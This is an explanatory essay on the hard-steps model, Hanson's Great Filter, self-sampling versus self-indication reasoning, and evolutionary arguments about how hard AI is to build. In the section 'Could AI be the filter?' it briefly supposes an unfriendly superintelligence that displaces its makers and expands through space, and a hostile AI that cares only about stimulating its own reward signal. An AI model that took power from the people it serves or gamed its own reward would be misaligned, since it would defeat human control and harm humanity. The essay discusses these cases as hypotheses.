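Life and geology set the pace at which oxygen rose, while the brightening Sun will close the window. As Hanson's reply points out, the alternative still needs to explain why these processes have similar timescales, and Mills and colleagues do not explain it. They suggest that oxygen might rise faster on other planets, in which case we may have arrived late only because it rose slowly on Earth.

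### Watson's revised count

Watson (2025) combines the two explanations in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*. He keeps the hard steps but accepts that each could take hundreds of millions of years to transform the planet. Oxygen-releasing photosynthesis evolved about half a billion years before oxygen built up in the air. More than a billion years passed between the origin of complex cells and the rise of large animals. Watson suggests that during this time algae and fungi spread onto land and sped up weathering, which helped cause severe ice ages and a burst of evolution after them.

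These delays were not spent waiting for an improbable event, so they should not count towards the number of hard steps. Subtracting 1.5 billion years of delays from the four billion that have passed leaves 2.5 billion. Dividing this by the one billion years remaining gives 2.5, in line with Watson's new estimate of two or three hard steps. With Graham and colleagues' starting date and longest future, the same calculation gives about 1.6, close to the one or two that Carter proposed in 1983.

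Watson considers oxygen-releasing photosynthesis a good candidate for a hard step because it evolved only once. His earlier suggestion that cyanobacteria suppressed their rivals weakens this evidence. He is less sure that the evolution of complex cells was a hard step, since they appeared comparatively soon after oxygen levels rose.

### Whether our existence is evidence

Carter held that life on Earth is no evidence that life starts easily. Whitmire (2025), in *The Abiogenesis Timescale*, objects that we should ask how likely life was before it began, when Earth was an ordinary lifeless planet. Starting from equal probabilities for easy and hard origins, he calculates a probability above 91% that life starts easily. Baak and Snoek (2026) adopt his reasoning in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*. But his argument does not remove the selection effect, since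 a planet where life never began would have no observers. Whitmire treats Carter's argument about the timing of intelligence as a separate matter.

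## What the model implies for the Great Filter and artificial intelligence

Even two or three hard steps would greatly affect how common life is elsewhere. Watson concluded that complex life should be much rarer than bacteria, because hard steps separate the two, and that intelligence should be rarer still, because it requires at least one more. This agrees with the Rare Earth hypothesis, which the palaeontologist Peter Ward and the astronomer Donald Brownlee proposed in 2000. They held that microbes may be common in the universe but animals very rare, mainly because few planets offer the stable conditions animals need. On Watson's model, complex life would be rare even on planets with the right conditions. However, the model does not imply that microbes are common, since the origin of bacteria is probably one of his four steps.

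### How rare is intelligence?

The Space.com article *Intelligence* reports that each of Watson's four steps has a chance of 10% or less, so the chance of completing all four is at most 0.1⁴, or 0.01%. If 10% is each step's chance over the whole habitable window, the bound drops by a further factor of up to 24, to as low as about one planet in 240,000, because the steps must happen in one particular order out of 24.

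The 10% chance per step is only an upper limit. The dates of the steps show that they were hard but not how hard, so they cannot be used to measure the actual chance. In a galaxy with ten billion planets like Earth, about 40,000 would produce intelligence if each step had a 10% chance. If each had a 0.1% chance, only about one such galaxy in 2,400 would produce any.

Seth Shostak of the SETI Institute, which searches for extraterrestrial intelligence, replied in the same article that nobody can estimate such a probability from a single example without fully understanding how evolution works. This is a good objection to any particular figure, but a weaker one to Watson's ranking, which requires only that hard steps separate bacteria from complex life and complex life from us.

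Centauri Dreams' *Life as Rarity in the Cosmos* (2008) says the model implies that a typical civilisation arises late, on a planet whose biosphere is already old, and that the systems around it may have some forms of life but probably no intelligence. Watson told Space.com that the model predicts only when intelligence can arise. Once observers exist, they might find new places to live. The Great Filter, which is Robin Hanson's idea and not Watson's, concerns whether they usually do.

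### The Great Filter

Hanson began by observing that nobody has colonised our Solar System or, as far as we can tell, any other. He found this surprising because life on Earth spreads into every niche it can reach. Even if most members of an advanced civilisation preferred to stay home, a few could start an expansion that would fill galaxies and visibly alter them. He gave our descendants a better than one in a thousand chance of starting such an expansion within a million years. Yet none of the billion trillion stars in our past universe seems to have produced one.

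Something must therefore make it very unlikely that dead matter leads to a visible, expanding civilisation, and Hanson called this the Great Filter. He listed nine stages along the path, from the right star system through simple cells, complex cells and tool-using animals to colonisation. The filter is the combined improbability of all nine, so no single stage has to account for all of it.

Let q be the chance that a star produces a civilisation like ours, and r the chance that such a civilisation goes on to expand visibly. With N stars and no visible expansion, we should expect

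$$N\,q\,r \lesssim 1, \qquad N \approx 10^{21}$$

If hard steps make q as small as 10⁻²¹, we would see no other civilisations even if every civilisation like ours went on to expand, so no future catastrophe is needed to explain their absence. But hard steps do not necessarily make q that small. At Watson's ceiling of 10% for each step, q is about 4 × 10⁻⁶. Roughly four million billion civilisations would then have reached our stage, and almost all of them must have failed to expand.

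Hanson worked out how hard the steps might have to be. He supposed that nine biological steps had expected waits averaging 30 billion years, that 1% of stars could support them, and that we have a 1% chance of avoiding self-destruction or a permanent ban on colonisation. A 30-billion-year wait gives each step a 1% chance of happening within about 0.3 billion years. But the steps can fall anywhere in the window, so by the formula for ordered steps the average wait would have to be nearer 100 billion years. With Watson's four steps and the same two 1% assumptions, it would have to be about 40 trillion years. Earth's record is compatible with all of these figures.

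In *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026) propose that the two great obstacles in evolution were the genetic code and symbolic language. A code is useless without machinery to interpret it, but in living cells the code also specifies that machinery. Both therefore have to arise together, along with the feedback that keeps them working. They argue that only a narrow range of evolutionary paths leads to this state, and that small disturbances push most others away from it.

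Their proposal is a conjecture about why certain steps are hard. It does not rely on the dates but is consistent with them. If there were two hard steps in Watson's window, the first would occur as early as bacteria appeared on Earth about 19% of the time.

A large filter behind us does not rule out another one ahead. The empty sky limits only the product of q and r, so if q is small enough to explain it, r could have any value. Given what we know, q could easily be that small. *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* cites an estimate by Sandberg and colleagues that our uncertainty about how often life begins spans more than 200 powers of ten. The absence of visible aliens is therefore only limited evidence that civilisations tend to fail after reaching our stage.

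### If the past had no hard steps

Mills and colleagues suggest that there may have been no hard steps in our past. Hanson replies on Overcoming Bias that, if so, very unlikely one-chance events must explain why we see no alien civilizations. A one-chance event either goes the right way at the outset or never does, so unlike a hard step, it does not become more likely as time passes. For example, a planet may form around the wrong kind of star.

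The Great Filter could lie behind us or ahead of us. Mills and colleagues predict that if there were no hard steps, signs of technology should be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. Hanson points out that the absence of hard steps would put the filter ahead of us. Either civilisations at our stage would have only one chance at an extremely unlikely event they need in order to expand, or visible expansion would be impossible. He thinks an obstacle ahead is unlikely to be a hard step of the usual kind, because he expects that if we do expand, we will do so in far less than a million years, which is too short for such a step.

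In Hanson's later model of expanding civilisations, the chance that a planet has produced a civilisation rises as the nth power of time, where n is the number of hard steps. With four hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long is ten thousand times as likely to produce one. Most civilisations should therefore appear in the distant future, around small stars that outlast the Sun. Hanson explains our early arrival by supposing that expanding civilisations will fill the universe and leave no room for later ones. He estimates that they arise about once per million galaxies.

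### What our existence says about the filter

People disagree about whether our existence can help locate the filter. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) uses a coin toss to explain the two main rules for reasoning from our existence. God creates ten people if a fair coin lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails. Each person is in a separate numbered room, and you discover that you are in one of the first ten.

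Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of the group of observers you belong to. Suppose a coin toss determines how many people are placed in numbered rooms. After heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, but after tails only 1% of people are. Before you learn your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. Learning that you are in one of the first ten rooms raises the probability of heads to 100/101.

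Under the self-indication assumption, you would start by thinking tails a hundred times as likely as heads, because tails produces a hundred times as many people. Learning your room number exactly cancels this, so you would then think the two equally likely.

Carter's argument relies on the self-sampling assumption, under which our existence is not evidence that evolution often produces intelligent life. Our existence is evidence of this under the self-indication assumption, which favours hypotheses with many civilisations like ours, and so hypotheses in which intelligent life evolves easily. If it does evolve easily, the absence of visible alien civilisations implies that most of the Great Filter lies ahead of us.

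Grace's *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter* (2010) compared three rules for anthropic reasoning. Two of them reliably implied that we underestimate the risk of human extinction. The third, the self-sampling assumption, gave different results for some parameter values.

People who accept the self-indication assumption can still reply that advanced civilisations might run computer simulations containing vast numbers of people with experiences like ours. The assumption would then strongly favour the hypothesis that we are simulated, which requires some civilisations to survive long enough to run the simulations. *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, which tests Hanson's model of expanding civilisations under different rules, includes this possibility, and the self-indication assumption then no longer implies doom. Accepting this reply means taking seriously the idea that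 the empty galaxy we see is not real.

### Could AI be the filter?

Artificial intelligence is one candidate for a filter ahead of us. The Conversation's *AI may be to blame for our failure to make contact* suggests that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, may be so hard to survive that most civilisations never spread into space.

An AI that displaced its makers might spread through space. Hanson remarked that the disaster ahead "can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible". According to Shulman and Bostrom, Katja Grace argued that AI should be better than its makers at overcoming barriers to interstellar travel. If so, then on the self-indication assumption, which puts most of the filter ahead of us, the absence of visible alien civilizations is evidence against AI that powerful.

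Gregory Lewis developed the point in *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter* (2015). If many civilisations reach our stage and most of them build an expanding AI, we should see the results. So the more confident we are that the filter lies ahead of us rather than behind us, the less we should expect such AIs to be the main danger.

Hard steps could be a filter that acts before any species develops AI. Lewis allows that intelligent life might have a one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of arising on a given planet and then only a one in ten chance of surviving the development of AI. AI would then be extremely dangerous, but the sky would be empty because intelligent life so rarely arises. His argument counts against AI as the explanation for the empty sky, but it doesn't show that AI is safe.

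Readers discussing *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, a version of the essay on the forum LessWrong, suggested two ways AI could still be the filter. One is that AIs expand at almost the speed of light. Even from the far side of our galaxy, an AI travelling at 99.9% of light speed would arrive about a century after the first sign of it, so young civilisations would almost always see an empty sky.

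We have to explain why Earth is still uncolonised as well as why we see no sign of AIs expanding through space. If such expansions were common, AIs would have colonised most suitable planets long ago, and most civilisations that saw no sign of them would have arisen much earlier than ours.

The other suggestion is that a hostile AI might not want to expand. It might, for example, care only about stimulating its own reward signal, which it could do without expanding. This could be true of any one AI, but it would have to be true of almost all hostile AIs to account for most of the filter, because a few exceptions among billions of civilisations would spread widely enough to be visible across the sky.

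### From evolution to engineering

The hard-steps model also bears on whether engineers can build human-level AI. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers argued that they probably can, since evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. Shulman and Bostrom object that this argument ignores the selection effect, because we would find that intelligence had evolved on our planet even if it evolved on only one life-bearing planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

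In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman compares intelligence with sonar. Observers could have evolved on a planet without sonar, so finding it on Earth is evidence that it is not extremely hard to evolve. Finding intelligence on Earth does not provide the same evidence, because observers could not have evolved without it.

Carter's reasoning partly repairs the argument for AI, because the time at which we evolved is evidence against a long chain of hard steps. Shulman and Bostrom cite Hanson's calculation that with seven hard steps and 1.1 billion years left, 21% of successful planets would have produced intelligence as early as Earth did. With a hundred steps, the same formula gives about one in five billion. Luck therefore could not have sped up the evolution of our brains through hundreds of separate improvements.

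Engineers already have computers and do not need to reinvent cells, so the steps that matter most for AI are those since nervous systems appeared. Suppose there were five hard steps, the last was our own arrival, and nervous systems appeared about 600 million years ago. The model then gives a 56% chance that none of the other four steps came after nervous systems, a 35% chance that one did, and a 9% chance that two or more did. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that at most one hard step is likely in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

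One such step could still be almost impossibly hard. In *Try-Menu-Combo Filter Steps*, Hanson also describes a kind of step that would count as several. Suppose a species needs a particular combination of eyes, hands and stomach, and evolution slowly adds new versions of each. The chance that all the right versions are available grows as a power of time, as does the chance of completing several hard steps. However, such a step should also take up as much of the window as several steps would, so it is unlikely to fit into the last half billion years.

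The intelligence of other animals also suggests that evolution can get from a primitive nervous system to a fairly clever animal without extraordinary luck. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses evolved large nervous systems, memory and tool use. Crows and elephants also evolved considerable intelligence on separate branches. Our existence did not require any of this, so the selection effect cannot explain it.

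According to Shulman, three possibilities remain. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve, there may be a hard step between clever animals and humans, or the shared ancestor may have had an unusually good design for a nervous system. Timing provides little evidence about the third possibility. If nervous systems evolve quickly but the first design to appear usually blocks better ones, most planets never evolve human-level intelligence, and the history of those that do looks ordinary.

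The choice between the self-indication and self-sampling assumptions matters here too. Before we consider any other evidence, the self-indication assumption makes it 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely that intelligence evolves easily as that its evolution is extremely hard. Our late arrival then suggests that intelligence typically takes several billion years to evolve and does so fairly reliably. But the same assumption would also make us certain that infinitely many observers like us exist, if we gave that idea any chance at all. Shulman and Bostrom find that the self-sampling assumption gives mixed and perhaps moderate support for the view that intelligence was not exceedingly hard to evolve.

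Shulman and Bostrom also estimated how much computation it would take to repeat the evolution of brains. They assumed that about 10²⁵ neurons are alive at any time in all animals, including insects, and that a billion years of evolution would be simulated in one year. They calculated that this would require a computer performing 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second, though the lower end should be nearer 10³⁴ given their own inputs. The fastest supercomputer of the time performed 10¹⁶. Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste, but Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether this would reduce the computation by a factor of 10⁵ or 10²⁵.

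Later forecasts, including Ajeya Cotra's work on "biological anchors", used an estimate of the computation performed by evolution as an upper bound on what human-level AI would need. That bound can be too low if any hard steps came after simple nervous systems evolved. If only one planet in a million gets from simple nervous systems to human intelligence, repeating the process reliably would take about a million times as much computation. If all the hard steps came earlier, the bound is unaffected.

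Even if the evolution of the brain included a hard step, that would not show that AI is hard to build. Shulman points out that people mastered fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission, all of which are relatively hard for evolution to produce. Measured AI abilities are now more direct evidence of feasibility. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the length of the software tasks AI can complete is growing rapidly.
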